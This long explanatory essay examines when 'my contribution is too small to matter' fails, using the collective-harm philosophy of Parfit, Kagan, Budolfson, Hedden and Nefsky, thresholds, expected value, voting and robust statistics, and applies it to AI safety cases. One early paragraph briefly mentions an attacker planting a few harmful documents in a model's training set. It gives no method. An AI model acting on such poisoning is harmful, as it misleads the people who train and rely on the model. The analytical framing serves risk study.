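# When "My Contribution Barely Matters" Fails in Reasoning About AI Safety

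## The argument that one contribution is too small to matter

People often excuse an act or dismiss a risk because one contribution is tiny compared with the total. They say, for example, that one car does not change the climate, or that one vote among millions does not pick the president. In such cases, many people together bring about a bad outcome, although no single act seems to make a difference to it. Nefsky calls this the problem of collective harm in *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm*, and philosophers have argued about it since at least the 1970s.

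The same reasoning appears in disputes about artificial intelligence. When authors sued Meta for using their books to build language models, an expert witness for the company estimated that a single book had changed a model's performance on standard benchmarks by less than 0.06%, "a meaningless change no different from noise", according to a *Vanity Fair* article quoted by Vincent, who writes about the value of data. Yet the judge in one such suit, *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms*, in the US District Court for the Northern District of California, began the order by observing that a model's performance depends on the amount and quality of its data. Both statements can be true, because the books together may be worth a great deal even if each one, on the company's figure, is worth next to nothing.

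*Training data* is the material, much of it text, from which a model learns. In a *training run*, a large cluster of chips processes that data, often for weeks or months. The model makes predictions, and software slightly adjusts its billions of internal numbers so that its next predictions are slightly better. A *frontier laboratory* is a company, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, that builds the most capable general-purpose models of the day.

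The argument from smallness matters for AI safety in at least four cases. An attacker plants a few harmful documents among an enormous number of harmless ones in a training set. A model sees a rare example once during training, and a later output may depend on it. One frontier laboratory considers slowing down while its rivals carry on. One person or machine controls a tiny share of the world's computing power. In each case, someone can correctly calculate that the contribution is a very small fraction of the total.

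### Three premises

Written out, the argument runs like this:

1. My input is a small share of the total.
2. An input with a small share has a small effect.
3. I may ignore a small effect when I decide what to do.

The argument is that my share of the input is small, so my effect is small, so I may ignore my input. The share is calculated by simple division and is usually correct, which makes the rest of the argument seem precise. The step from share to effect is a factual claim about how inputs produce outcomes, and a person can get the share exactly right and the effect wrong by a factor of a million. Whether we may ignore small effects is a question of ethics and rational choice, which more data about the input will not settle.

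The argument goes wrong partly by misjudging what counts as small. A donation to famine relief that saves one person has a large effect by any ordinary measure, but the donor may conclude that it does nothing significant for anyone because the famine remains about as large as before. The philosopher Glover (2003), in *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej*, the Polish translation of a 1975 essay, treats this as an error of context. His English term for it is a "size illusion", according to the course notes in Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021). Glover still accepts the argument where the small increments never add up to a harm that anybody could notice. If everyone else in the country saves electricity during a shortage and one household leaves its heater on, he is inclined to say that the household does no harm.

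People often combine this argument with a different one, that the outcome would happen anyway. Glover's example is a scientist who takes a job in chemical weapons research and says, truthfully, that someone else will do the work otherwise. Rendall (2015), in *Carbon leakage and the argument from no difference*, finds the same defence among critics of cutting carbon emissions. This defence doesn't depend on the size of the contribution. The scientist could design the whole weapon, and refusing would still not prevent it if an equally good replacement were ready. Testing this defence requires finding out what other people would do, while testing the argument from a small share requires finding out what the contribution does. A laboratory that says "we are only one of many, and the others would release it anyway" is using both arguments, and refuting one does not refute the other.

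Nefsky divides the possible replies to "it won't make a difference" into two groups. Some people deny the claim and argue that the individual act does make a difference, or at least might. Others accept the claim but argue that there is still a reason to act differently, usually based on fairness or on membership in a group that does harm. Nefsky doubts this second strategy. She argues that an appeal to fairness or group membership fails unless the individual act could play a significant instrumental role in the outcome. If she is right, even people who do not judge acts by their consequences alone need to consider what a contribution actually does.

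### Share, average effect, marginal effect, expected effect

The word "contribution" can refer to several quantities, and most of the confusion comes from inferring one from another. Suppose a hundred villagers each carry one sandbag to the riverbank to build a wall. If the wall has at least 95 bags, it holds and prevents a million dollars in damage. With fewer, the water comes over and does as much damage as it would with no wall.

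Each villager's *share* is their contribution divided by the total of all contributions of its kind, which here is one bag in a hundred, or 1%. The share doesn't measure a bag's effect on the flood. The *average effect* is the total effect of all the contributions divided by their number, which gives $10,000 a bag. The *marginal effect* is the difference between what happens with a contribution and what would have happened without it. Here it is zero for every villager, because 99 bags would also have held the river. The five spare bags are a *buffer*, which keeps the total away from the point where the outcome changes.

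The villagers did not know this when they set out. Imagine one of them at dusk, unsure how many neighbours will come, who puts the chance that exactly 94 others will bring a bag at 3%. In that one case the villager's own bag is the ninety-fifth and is worth the full million. In all other cases it is worth nothing. The *expected effect* adds up the possible marginal effects, each weighted by its probability, and comes to $30,000, three times the average effect. (Philosophers disagree about how often real situations offer a chance like that.)

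If only 95 villagers had come, each bag would have had a marginal effect of a million dollars, and the 95 marginal effects would have added up to $95 million, although the village would have saved only $1 million. Marginal effects can add up to more or less than the total effect. *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time*, a blog essay, has a smaller example in which a debater wins by two votes to one, and the debater and the two judges in the majority each made the difference between winning and losing.

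If every bag prevented $10,000 of damage regardless of how many others lay beside it, the average and marginal effects would agree, and a villager could find the effect of one bag by dividing the total by a hundred. Anyone who infers a small effect from a small share is assuming something close to this, usually without saying so. Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, writes that a person's share has "no particular connection at all to the actual results" of that person's act.

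### Parfit's five mistakes

The best-known treatment of these errors is "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics", a chapter in the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984).

Parfit begins with the Share-of-the-Total View, which credits each member of a group with an equal part of whatever the group achieves. He tests it on a case in which floodwater has trapped a hundred miners, and a lift will bring them up if four people stand on a platform as a counterweight. Four people are on their way. A fifth could join them, or could go elsewhere and save ten other lives alone. By joining, the fifth rescuer would be credited with twenty lives, which is more than ten, so the view recommends joining. Ten people then die needlessly, since the other four were enough. In a second version, only four people can come, all four are needed, and one of them could instead save fifty other people alone.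 A quarter-share of the miners is only 25 lives, so the view recommends saving the fifty, which leaves all hundred miners to die.

The share overstates the act's effect in the first mine and understates it in the second. Parfit instead uses the marginal effect, which is the difference between everything that happens if a person acts and everything that happens if the person does something else.

The second mistake Parfit identifies is to suppose that, when an act is right or wrong because of its effects, only the effects of that single act count. If two people shoot a victim at the same moment and either bullet alone would have killed, neither shot changes whether the victim dies, yet both people plainly act wrongly. Philosophers call this overdetermination. Parfit says that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together do harm. Nefsky asks why an act that changes nothing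 should count as part of the set, and she notes that Parfit later admitted that his rules for membership left out the acts he meant to include.

The third mistake is to ignore small chances. Parfit takes an estimate that a voter in a large and closely fought American state has about one chance in a hundred million of deciding a presidential election. There were then some two hundred million Americans. If the better candidate's victory is worth an average of $b$ to each of them, one vote has an expected benefit of

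$$\frac{200{,}000{,}000 \times b}{100{,}000{,}000} = 2b,$$

and the vote is worth casting, from an impartial point of view, whenever $b$ is more than half of what it costs to vote. Large stakes cancel a small probability. So does repetition. An engineer might be inclined to neglect a one-in-a-million chance that some reactor component causes a catastrophe on a given day. But ten reactors with a thousand such components each would run that risk a million times in a hundred days, and the odds of at least one catastrophe in that period would be about 63%.

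The last two mistakes are ignoring very small effects and ignoring imperceptible ones when they fall on very many people. As an example of small effects, a commuter who drives instead of taking the bus may delay a thousand other people by two seconds each. None of them has much of a complaint, but the total delay is over half an hour, probably more than the driver saved. To illustrate imperceptible effects, Parfit imagines a thousand wounded men in a desert and a thousand people who each pour a pint of water into a cart. The men will share the water equally, so each pint gives each man an extra thousandth of a pint, too little to notice. If imperceptible benefits count for nothing, no one has a reason to add more water once the cart holds enough to make the next drop unnoticeable.

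Parfit argues that this cannot be right. Suppose each man already has a tenth of a pint. If an unnoticeable change cannot relieve anyone's thirst, then none of the remaining nine hundred pints relieves anyone, and a man with a full pint would suffer as much as a man with a tenth of one. Since that is absurd, Parfit concludes that pain can become less bad by amounts too small to detect. Kagan finds imperceptible differences in pain hard to take seriously. He suspects that in many alleged cases of imperceptible effects, most acts have no effect and one act triggers a large one.

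Parfit also describes a case where the excuse is valid. If the cart is already full with a thousand pints, adding another only sends water down the drain, so someone who knows this has no reason to add theirs.

Glover had used a thought experiment to reach a similar verdict on tiny harms. A hundred armed bandits raid a village where a hundred villagers each have a plate of a hundred beans for lunch, and each bandit steals one plate. The following week the bandits have moral qualms, so each takes one bean from every plate instead. No villager could notice the loss of one bean. If unnoticeable harms count as zero, no bandit has done anything wrong, even though the whole village goes hungry again. Glover's remedy is a *principle of divisibility*: where harm is a matter of degree, and a hundred acts like mine together make a noticeable difference, I have caused a hundredth of that difference.

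Dividing by a hundred looks a lot like the share-of-the-total accounting that fails in the mine. It works in the village because each bean taken leaves a plate slightly emptier, and these losses add up. Glover does not extend it to elections, where a vote has no effect on who governs unless it changes the winner. Whether dividing is appropriate depends on how the contributions combine.

### How inputs combine

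A situation's *response function* is the rule that connects each combination of inputs with an outcome. Economists studying public goods (benefits that reach everyone, including people who paid nothing, such as flood defences) traditionally assumed that this rule was a simple sum. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) described two practically important alternatives. Under a *weakest-link* rule the smallest contribution sets the level for everybody, and under a *best-shot* rule the largest one does.

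Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, applied the idea to computer security, using the example of a city wall. If the wall's strength depends on all the work that went into it, the builders' efforts add up. If attackers will climb over at the lowest point, the city's safety depends on the worst builder. If there are several walls and only the highest matters, it depends on the best builder. Varian adds that many real systems are mixtures of these cases.

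Two more rules are the average and the *threshold*, where the outcome changes abruptly once total input reaches a certain level. The table shows the outcome under each rule for five contributions of 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8 units, and what happens when one contribution changes.

| Rule | 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | The 4 drops to 0 | The 8 rises to 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 30 | 26 | 42 |
| Average | 6 | 5.2 | 8.4 |
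| Threshold at a total of 28 | success | failure | success |
| Weakest link | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Best shot | 8 | 8 | 20 |

The person who gives 4 units supplies about 13% of the total. Without that contribution, the sum and the average fall by the same 13%. The threshold outcome changes from success to failure, the weakest-link result drops to zero, and the best-shot result stays the same.

Sum and average behave alike in the table because the number of contributors stays at five. As the group grows, one contribution still changes the sum by the same amount, but it changes the average by less. A single 0 among four 6s lowers the average to 4.8, while a single 0 among ninety-nine 6s lowers it only to 5.94. Under a weakest-link rule, the result is 0 in both groups.

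Adding more parts or people can even make a system less reliable. A machine that needs all of its hundred parts, each independently 99% reliable, works only 37% of the time. In Varian's model, when people's costs of effort vary, adding people makes a system more reliable if reliability depends on their total effort, and less reliable if it depends on whoever makes the least effort. Large numbers also matter in best-shot situations, where one success is enough. If a thousand burglars each have an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of opening a safe, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%, even though each could truthfully say that their own attempt would almost certainly fail.

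People seem to respond to the rule for combining their contributions. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer predicted that free riding (enjoying a shared benefit without helping to provide it) would be least common under weakest link, where the lowest contribution decides the result, and most common under best shot, where the highest does. Their experiments strongly confirmed this. It makes sense because shirking visibly spoils the result under weakest link, while a second-best effort is wasted under best shot.

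### One wild value among a hundred

Statisticians can measure precisely how much damage a few bad inputs can do. If ninety-nine of a hundred temperature readings are exactly 10 degrees and a fault turns the last one into 1,000,000, the mean jumps to about 10,010. A larger error would raise the mean further, without limit. The median, the middle value when the readings are in order, stays at 10. The faulty reading makes up 1% of the data in both calculations.

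The *breakdown point* of a statistic is the largest fraction of the data that can be arbitrarily wrong while the result stays within fixed bounds. Davies and Gather (2005) credit Hampel with introducing the idea in 1968. MIT lecture notes, *Robustness, breakdown points, and 1-dimensional location M-estimators* (2003), work out the standard cases. The mean has a breakdown point of zero because a single wrong value can move it by any amount. The minimum and maximum, which correspond to the weakest-link and best-shot rules, also have a breakdown point of zero, although a wrong value must be low enough to move the minimum or high enough to move the maximum. The median of 100 readings stays within bounds when 49 of them are arbitrarily wrong, but not when 50 are.

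This bears on machine learning because models also learn from data that may contain bad entries. University of Washington's *Introduction to robust statistics* (2025), the opening lecture of a course, covers how to estimate the true centre of a distribution after an adversary has added false data. According to the lecture, the ordinary mean "fails horribly" as soon as there is any corruption. For bell-shaped data, a large sample and a small corrupted fraction, the median is off by at most about 2.5 standard deviations times that fraction, so 1% of false data shifts it by at most about a fortieth of a standard deviation. For less well-behaved data, the lecture recommends throwing out the highest and lowest values and averaging the rest.

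However, a faulty reading can shift the mean without limit only if the reading itself has no limit. If the thermometer can only show temperatures from 0 to 20 degrees, one faulty reading in a hundred shifts the mean by at most a tenth of a degree, and one in a million by at most a hundred-thousandth. In this case, a small share does imply a small effect, provided that no threshold is close by. A ballot paper is capped in a similar way, because it can add only one vote. A document in a training set has a limited length, but we can't tell from its length how much a model will learn from it.

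## Thresholds and small chances of large effects

The villager at dusk had a reason to carry a sandbag because there was a small chance that exactly 94 neighbours would bring one too. Several consequentialists (philosophers who judge acts by their results) have argued that the same reasoning applies to much larger groups, such as the millions of people who buy meat. They say a single purchase probably changes nothing but might change a great deal, so the buyer should treat it as having the average effect.

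Peter Singer made this argument in 1980, Alastair Norcross in 2004 and Kagan in 2011. In *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, Budolfson (2018) quotes all three and argues that their shared reasoning is invalid.

### One chance in T of causing T

Norcross supposes that 250 million Americans eat an average of 25 chickens a year, or 6.25 billion birds in all. If one of them gave up chicken, the industry would not respond. If they all did, it would breed billions fewer birds. So there must be some number of people, far below 250 million, whose change of diet would make producers cut back. Norcross guesses 10,000 and adds that the true figure doesn't matter. Ten thousand people eat a quarter of a million chickens a year, so producers breed 250,000 fewer each time another 10,000 people give up. One new vegetarian has a 1 in 10,000 chance of completing such a group, and the expected effect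 is

$$\frac{1}{10{,}000} \times 250{,}000 = 25 \text{ chickens a year.}$$

That is the number this person would have eaten. It is also the average effect, 6.25 billion chickens divided by 250 million people.

Kagan describes how the trigger might work in a shop. A butcher orders chickens in crates of 25 and sends for another crate whenever 25 more have sold. Whether a customer makes a difference depends on the day's total, not on who buys the twenty-fifth or fiftieth chicken. Suppose the shop sells 67 chickens in a day. If the fiftieth customer had not bought one, somebody else would have bought the fiftieth chicken and the butcher would still have ordered two crates, so none of the 67 customers made a difference. If the total had been exactly 50, every customer would have made a difference, because without any one of them the butcher would have ordered only one crate.

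A customer's place in the queue is therefore irrelevant, and a purchase matters only if the day's total is an exact multiple of 25. Someone who knows nothing about the day's sales has no reason to think a multiple of 25 more or less likely than a total one above it, two above it, and so on. The chance that a purchase matters is then 1 in 25, and its expected effect is 25 chickens divided by 25, or one chicken. For a crate of any other size $T$, the chance is $1/T$ and the order is $T$ chickens, so the expected effect is still one chicken. A shopper can therefore use the argument without knowing anything about the poultry trade, which is a large part of its appeal.

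Kagan's figure of 1 in 25 depends on treating all remainders as equally likely when the day's sales are divided by 25. Suppose the day's sales, including the shopper's own purchase, could be any number from 51 to 100 with equal probability. Two of those fifty totals, 75 and 100, are multiples of 25, so the chance that the purchase affects the order is 1 in 25. But if the shop always sells between 60 and 70 chickens, no possible total is a multiple of 25, and a shopper who knows this can buy one with no expected effect on the order.

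Kagan accepts an extreme version of this exception. In his example, a shopper receives proof that crates hold 25 chickens and that exactly 66 other people will buy a chicken that day. The shopper then knows that the purchase will change nothing, and Kagan agrees that a consequentialist has no objection to it, apart from the example it might set. He thinks people rarely have such information, while Budolfson thinks they often have information nearly as good.

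### Richard's T-shirts

In Budolfson's example, Richard prints paper T-shirts and sells them. They cost so little to make that he prints 20,000 at the start of every month and sells the leftovers to a neighbour, who burns them in a stove. Monthly sales have always been between 14,000 and 16,000. If they ever went above 18,000, he would print 25,000 the next month, so the sale that crossed this threshold would lead to 5,000 extra shirts. For one purchase to have an expected effect of one shirt, it would need a 1 in 5,000 chance of being that sale. Given the sales record, the chance is far lower, so Budolfson puts the expected effect at essentially zero.

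Suppose monthly sales follow a bell curve with a mean of 15,000 and a standard deviation of 500, so that about 95% of months fall between 14,000 and 16,000. The chance that exactly 18,000 other people buy a shirt is about 1 in 80 billion, and the expected effect of one more purchase is about 0.00000006 of a shirt.

But a bell curve is unreliable that far from its centre. Suppose there is also a 1% chance of an unusual month, perhaps because a celebrity wears the shirt, in which sales could be anything from 10,000 to 30,000. The chance of exactly 18,000 other buyers rises to about 1 in 2 million, and the expected effect rises to 0.0025 of a shirt. That is still very small, but it is about 40,000 times the first figure, and almost all of it comes from the chance of an unusual month.

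The general rule behind both sides' arithmetic is short. Let $f(k)$ be the outcome when $k$ people contribute, and let $p_k$ be the probability, given what I know, that exactly $k$ others will do so. If the number of others can be anything from 0 to $n-1$, the expected effect of my contribution is

$$E = \sum_{k=0}^{n-1} p_k\,[f(k+1)-f(k)].$$

If all $n$ possibilities are equally likely, each $p_k$ is $1/n$. The intermediate outcomes cancel, because each appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, which leaves the average effect, $[f(n)-f(0)]/n$. Allan Gibbard applied the same reasoning in 1971 to people who cheat on a strained gas supply, in a passage that Budolfson also quotes.

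When there is only one threshold, every bracket in the sum is zero except one, and the rule shrinks to

$$E = p \times J,$$

where $J$ is the size of the jump and $p$ is the probability that the others' contributions fall exactly one short of it. Singer, Norcross and Kagan are right when $p$ is about $1/n$. Budolfson's complaint is that they take this value for granted, although we usually know something about where the total will fall.

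### Do supply chains work like Richard's basement?

Budolfson argues that real supply chains contain similar buffers. Wholesalers and supermarkets sell out-of-date meat to dog food plants or to firms that turn it into animal feed, and every stage between the shopper and the farm has some slack like this. Even if one purchase raised the price of cattle by a cent, ranchers would hardly respond, because they tend to raise as many animals as they can afford to and accept whatever price they get. In a bad year, many feed their herds less. Those who graze leased government land usually keep as many animals as their permits allow.

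Hedden (2020), in *Consequentialism and Collective Action*, replies that a buffer moves thresholds further apart without removing them. A purchase becomes less likely to reach a threshold, but reaching it may have a larger effect. Ranchers who don't respond to a lower price this year will still have less money next year, and some may switch to sheep or leave the business. Hedden also points out that the argument can work even if the expected effect of buying a chicken is less than one chicken. If a chicken's suffering outweighs the pleasure of a hundred chicken meals, an expected effect of a hundredth of a chicken is enough.

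Waste alone does not show that purchases have no effect. Richard prints 20,000 shirts regardless of how many people buy them. A supermarket that always stocks 5% more meat than it expects to sell also throws some away, but its orders still depend on demand. If it expects to sell 1,000 more packs, it orders 1,050 more from its supplier.

Hedden also replies that shoppers usually lack the kind of information we were given about Richard's sales record and printing rule. Hardly anybody knows how many chickens the world eats, let alone how many more purchases would lead somebody to build another farm, and Hedden doubts that industry experts know either. Chappell (2020), in *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences*, adds that Budolfson's argument requires predictable demand, and demand may not be predictable if a growing number of people are changing their diets for moral reasons.

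A shopper who doesn't know the day's total can't treat a purchase as harmless just because it probably was. If the shopper found out the total, there would be a 1 in 25 chance of learning that the purchase had condemned 25 chickens, so the expected toll is still one chicken.

Ignorance isn't always enough, however. Hedden concedes that I might have no idea where demand or the thresholds are and still believe that they are far apart, for instance because the producer keeps them apart, as Richard does. Hedden sees little reason to expect this in a world market with many independent producers, none of whom controls the total.

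Budolfson has shown that logic alone cannot establish that the expected effect equals the average effect, and Hedden agrees. Hedden's case about meat looks stronger, at least over several years, because producers who ignored demand for long would lose money. But both rely on descriptions of how farmers behave, and measurements of how production responds to lasting changes in demand would do more to settle the question.

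### The chance of a decisive vote

The chance of affecting the result is easier to calculate for voting, because everyone knows where the threshold is. If a million other people vote for one of two candidates, and a tie goes to the worse one, my vote for the better candidate changes the result only if the others split 500,000 to 500,000. If I know nothing about how they will vote and think every split is equally likely, the chance of a tie among them is about 1 in a million, or one over the number of voters.

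Usually voters have polls. If my uncertainty about the better candidate's share of the vote follows a smooth curve $g$, the chance of an exact tie among $N$ other voters is approximately

$$p \approx \frac{g(0.5)}{N}.$$

The formula still divides by the number of voters, but the height of the curve at 50% matters just as much. The table assumes that the polls have a standard error of two percentage points and that the better candidate's victory is worth $200 million to the public.

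| What I know about the better candidate's support | Chance that my vote decides | Expected value of my vote |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, so every split is equally likely | 1 in 1 million | $200 |
| Polls put it at 50% | 1 in 50,000 | $4,000 |
| Polls put it at 52% | 1 in 83,000 | $2,400 |
| Polls put it at 60% | 1 in 13 billion | 1.5 cents |

My share of the votes is one in a million in every row, but the expected value of my vote changes. In the first row, it is $200, or the $200 million divided by a million voters. In a close race, it is many times higher. In the last row, it is too small to justify the walk to the polling station.

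More extreme figures come from assuming that we know voters' preferences exactly. If each of the million voters independently has exactly a 51% chance of choosing the better candidate, the probability of a tie is about 1 in $10^{90}$. But polls can't distinguish 51% from 50.5%, and nearly all of the chance of a tie comes from that uncertainty. Budolfson uses elections to illustrate how quickly a reliable lead makes a decisive vote almost impossible, but acknowledges a dispute over whether voters' information is good enough for such models. Hedden agrees that voting differs from buying chicken in this respect, since citizens can learn from polls roughly how close they are to the threshold.

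People sometimes object that courts, not voters, would decide any election close enough for one vote to matter. *Five Fallacies of Collective Harm* (Chappell 2021) calls this an example of the "chunky fallacy", the mistake of claiming that a system ignores small changes while admitting that it responds to large changes made up of small ones. If courts step in whenever the margin is below 500 votes, one vote can still move the margin from 499 to 500 and keep the election out of court. The threshold is now at 500 votes instead of at a tie, and the chance that one vote crosses it may be about the same. Crossing it could have a smaller effect, though, since the courts might have picked the same winner anyway.

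A voter may also be wrong about which candidate is better. If the voter is 75% confident and the stakes are equally large either way, the expected value in the table falls by half, because the 25% chance of doing harm cancels part of the 75% chance of doing good. Chappell points out that this is an objection to the voter's judgement of the candidates. It would apply equally to someone whose vote was certain to decide the election.

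### Harms with no sharp threshold

All of these calculations assume that there is a threshold somewhere. Nefsky denied this in a 2011 reply to Kagan, arguing that in some cases many acts together do serious harm even though no single act, at any point in the sequence, makes the outcome worse. If she is right, every bracket in the sum above is zero in such cases, so the sum is zero whatever the probabilities are.

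Kagan had tried to prove that such cases are impossible, using a version of Parfit's story about harmless torturers. A victim is wired to a machine with a thousand switches, each controlled by a different person. Each switch raises the current by too little for the victim to notice, but together they cause agony. Suppose we ask the victim, "Are you in pain?" With no switches on, the answer is no. If no switch changes how the victim feels, the answer must stay no as each one is turned on, even when all thousand are on and the victim is supposedly in agony. That is absurd, so Kagan concludes that at least one switch must change how the victim feels.

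He expects a small change from one setting to the next, not a sudden leap from comfort to pain. The victim might report mild discomfort ten times out of a hundred at one setting and eleven times at the next. Comparing the two settings directly might not even reveal the difference, which might show up only when the victim compares each with having the machine off. But if some switches do increase the pain, a torturer who doesn't know how many others will flip theirs is in the same position as the chicken buyer.

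Nefsky's main complaint is that this argument resembles the sorites paradox, an unsolved puzzle that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) traces to words with blurred boundaries, such as "heap". One grain of wheat is not a heap, and adding a single grain never seems to turn something that isn't a heap into one, so it appears to follow that no amount of wheat is a heap. The conclusion is plainly false, but philosophers disagree about which step to reject. According to Venkatesh's *Inefficacy, Pre-emption and Structural Injustice* (2023), Nefsky holds that a paradox of this sort needs solving, and that Kagan can't simply use it to refute his opponents.

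She also questions the victim's answers. A slightly stronger current might damage tissue in a way that changes what the victim says without changing how the pain feels. Even if two settings feel different, it doesn't follow that one feels worse.

In another of her examples, each angler in a village takes one fish too many. Kagan thinks that removing some particular fish tips the population into collapse. Nefsky suggests that there may be no sharp boundary between a population that can replenish itself and one that can't, and so no fish whose removal crosses it. Chappell (2013), in *Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms*, answers that the vagueness is in our phrase "a healthy ability to replenish", since the fish will have a definite number of young. If each fish removed slightly lowers the expected number of young, each angler does a little damage, even if nobody can say exactly when the population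 stopped being healthy.

Nefsky also imagines a meter that registers only whole kilovolts while somebody raises the voltage one nanovolt at a time. Once the voltage is close to a kilovolt, some mechanical or environmental disturbance may change the reading, so she says we shouldn't attribute the change to the last nanovolt. Chappell agrees. But given the disturbance at that moment, some minimum voltage was needed to change the reading, and Chappell holds that the nanovolt that reached this minimum, perhaps an earlier one, made the difference.

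This is slightly wrong in the same way as Kagan's first account of the butcher. If the voltage had already passed the minimum needed for a flip, removing any single nanovolt, early or late, would not have prevented it. The calculation of expected effects still holds. Suppose random disturbances are equally likely to put the flipping point anywhere within a range of a million nanovolts. Each extra nanovolt within that range then raises the chance of a flip by one in a million, so each has some expected effect even though the reading flips at a sharp threshold.

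Hedden gives a different argument about the torture machine, one that doesn't depend on what the victim says. If A is exactly as painful as B, and B is exactly as painful as C, then A is exactly as painful as C, just as with height. So if each setting were exactly as painful as the one before, setting 1,000 would be exactly as painful as setting 0, which it isn't. "Indistinguishable from" doesn't work like this, because differences too small to detect can add up to an obvious one. Even if the victim can't tell any two neighbouring settings apart, some neighbouring settings must differ in how painful they are.

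A defender of Nefsky could answer that only differences a person can detect matter morally, which would leave room for her conclusion even if hidden thresholds exist. Gunnemyr (2024), in *Making a vague difference*, argues that three leading theories of vagueness all imply a threshold in every case of collective harm, but not necessarily a perceptible one. Hedden's best reply is that some creature might feel pain of many different strengths without being able to form judgements about it. It could not tell any two of its pains apart, yet it would be very hard to believe that none of them was worse than any other, so detection seems to be the wrong test.

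Nefsky also has an objection that accepts that each torturer's act has an expected effect. With a single victim, each of a thousand torturers might cause an expected harm of only a fifth of a barely noticeable increase in pain. If each torturer gets a pleasant back massage for taking part, the massage seems to outweigh the harm, which would make taking part permissible. Chappell replies that this has little to do with small contributions. If a thousand massages together are worth more than the victim's whole agony, a consequentialist would have to accept the trade even if one person caused all the agony by pressing one button. If they are worth less, the average torturer must be doing more harm than the massage is worth. The case does raise a real difficulty about whether many small pleasures can outweigh one person's suffering, but that difficulty doesn't come from the expected effect of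 each act.

Nefsky's own solution, in *The Morality of Collective Harm*, is that an act can help bring about an outcome without making a difference to it.

### Infinite switches and two kinds of pain

Hedden defends the threshold argument in ordinary cases, but he gives two counterexamples to the claim that it always works. In one, infinitely many people each have a switch. If only finitely many flip theirs, everybody spends eternity in heaven, and if infinitely many do, everybody spends eternity in hell. Crossing this threshold makes an enormous difference, but no single flip can turn a finite number into an infinite one, so each person's chance of making a difference is exactly zero. Hedden doesn't think this matters much in practice, since we have no firm judgement about what people in such a strange situation ought to do.

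The other counterexample uses *parity*, which holds between two options when neither is better and they aren't exactly equal. A career in philosophy and one in journalism might be on a par. If they were exactly equal, an extra $100 a year would make the philosophy job better, but many people would still consider it neither better nor worse than the journalism job.

Hedden applies this to the torture machine. With no switches on, the victim feels throbbing pain of strength 1. One switch changes it to burning pain of strength 2, a second to throbbing pain of strength 3, and so on. Burning pain of one strength is on a par with throbbing pain one step stronger or weaker. So no single switch makes things worse, although all of them together take the victim from almost no pain to agony. If parity exists, then Kagan's claim that every such case contains a trigger is false. Hedden suspects that climate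 change may be partly like this, since a small increase in emissions makes some people's lives worse and others' better in ways that are hard to weigh against each other.

He still finds a reason not to flip. Suppose there are $n$ people, and I think it equally likely that any number of the others, from none to all, will flip their switches. The total number of flips will be from 1 to $n$ if I flip mine and from 0 to $n-1$ if I don't, and each total in the range has a probability of $1/n$. The totals from 1 to $n-1$ are equally likely either way, so they cancel. The remaining difference is that flipping gives a $1/n$ chance of the worst outcome, where everyone flips, while not flipping gives a $1/n$ chance of the best, where no one does. Under a decision rule called *prospectism*, this is enough to forbid flipping.

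But prospectism can forbid an act that I know will not make the outcome worse, which Hedden admits is strange. A rival rule from Miriam Schoenfield permits flipping because I know it will not make the outcome worse. Even prospectism would let me flip if I knew exactly how many others would, so the case against flipping, as with the butcher, depends on not knowing the total.

### A total that keeps rising

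Thresholds work differently for greenhouse gases than for the butcher's sales, because the gases keep accumulating while the butcher's count restarts each day. In *Climate Change and Individual Obligations*, Nefsky discusses an objection from Budolfson and others. Suppose one car trip pushes emissions past a level at which some new harm begins. Without that trip, the world's other drivers would have reached the same level an imperceptible moment later, so the trip would only have made the harm begin that much sooner.

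John Broome has replied that the atmosphere is chaotic, so even a tiny change in timing could alter the place or strength of a storm. Nefsky answers that such a change is as likely to prevent a storm as to cause one, so the two chances cancel. She accepts that one person's emissions could cause harm if global emissions eventually peak right at a threshold, because other people's emissions would not have crossed it anyway, but she considers this extremely unlikely.

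Making a harm start sooner still has some effect. If a permanent harm starts a microsecond sooner, people suffer it for a microsecond longer, and enough car trips could make it start years sooner. The dispute over whether that microsecond matters is the same as the one over whether an imperceptible difference in pain matters.

Nefsky also objects that the expected effect can't explain a difference that most of us see between two drivers. Ms. Lavish goes for a pleasure drive in a large SUV most Sundays, often flies away for the weekend and heats an indoor pool. Ms. Green lives frugally and occasionally drives to the woods to hike. If two of their trips produce the same emissions and the same enjoyment, then judged by expected effect, either both trips are wrong or neither is. Nye, Youngman and Williams (2024), in *Strategic collective action and the proportionality of reasons to expected benefits*,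 defend the approach partly because people also need to choose between good causes, and on any plausible theory they should put more time into the efforts that are more likely to achieve something. The expected effect is useful for that comparison. How much anyone must give up to achieve a better expected effect is a separate moral question, and Green has already given up much more than Lavish.

### Before calling a contribution negligible

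The formula for a single threshold also gives a test. If contributing costs me $c$, I can ignore the threshold only when $p \times J$ is smaller than $c$, that is, when the chance of being exactly one short is below $c/J$. The jump for the village wall was worth $1 million, so a villager who values the effort of carrying a sandbag at $10 can ignore the threshold only if that chance is below 1 in 100,000.

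Being fairly sure that the wall will have plenty of bags is not enough reason to skip bringing one. Suppose a villager is 99% confident of this and spreads the remaining 1% evenly over a hundred other totals, including 94, the one at which the villager's bag is decisive. The chance of bringing the decisive bag is then 1 in 10,000. That gives the bag an expected value of $100, so the villager should carry it even though it probably won't matter.

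Sometimes we know enough to be sure that a contribution will make no difference. Nye and colleagues borrow an example from Nefsky in which three people find two starving hikers beside a vending machine. Granola bars cost $4 each and the machine gives no change. One person has a $5 bill, another has a $10 bill and the third has only a quarter. The two bills buy three bars with $3 left over, so the quarter adds nothing. Its small size isn't the reason, since a dollar coin would be only a sixteenth of the money but would bring the total to $16 and buy a fourth bar.

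With the machine, everyone can see the total, the price and the money left over. Elsewhere, a person has to estimate how far the total is from the nearest threshold, how much it could vary, and how large the effect of crossing the threshold would be. A long record of steady totals helps, as it did with Richard's T-shirts, but only if whatever kept them steady is still in place. A buffer that has lasted for years may disappear if the people who maintain it decide it costs too much, or if many contributors change their behaviour at once for the same reason.

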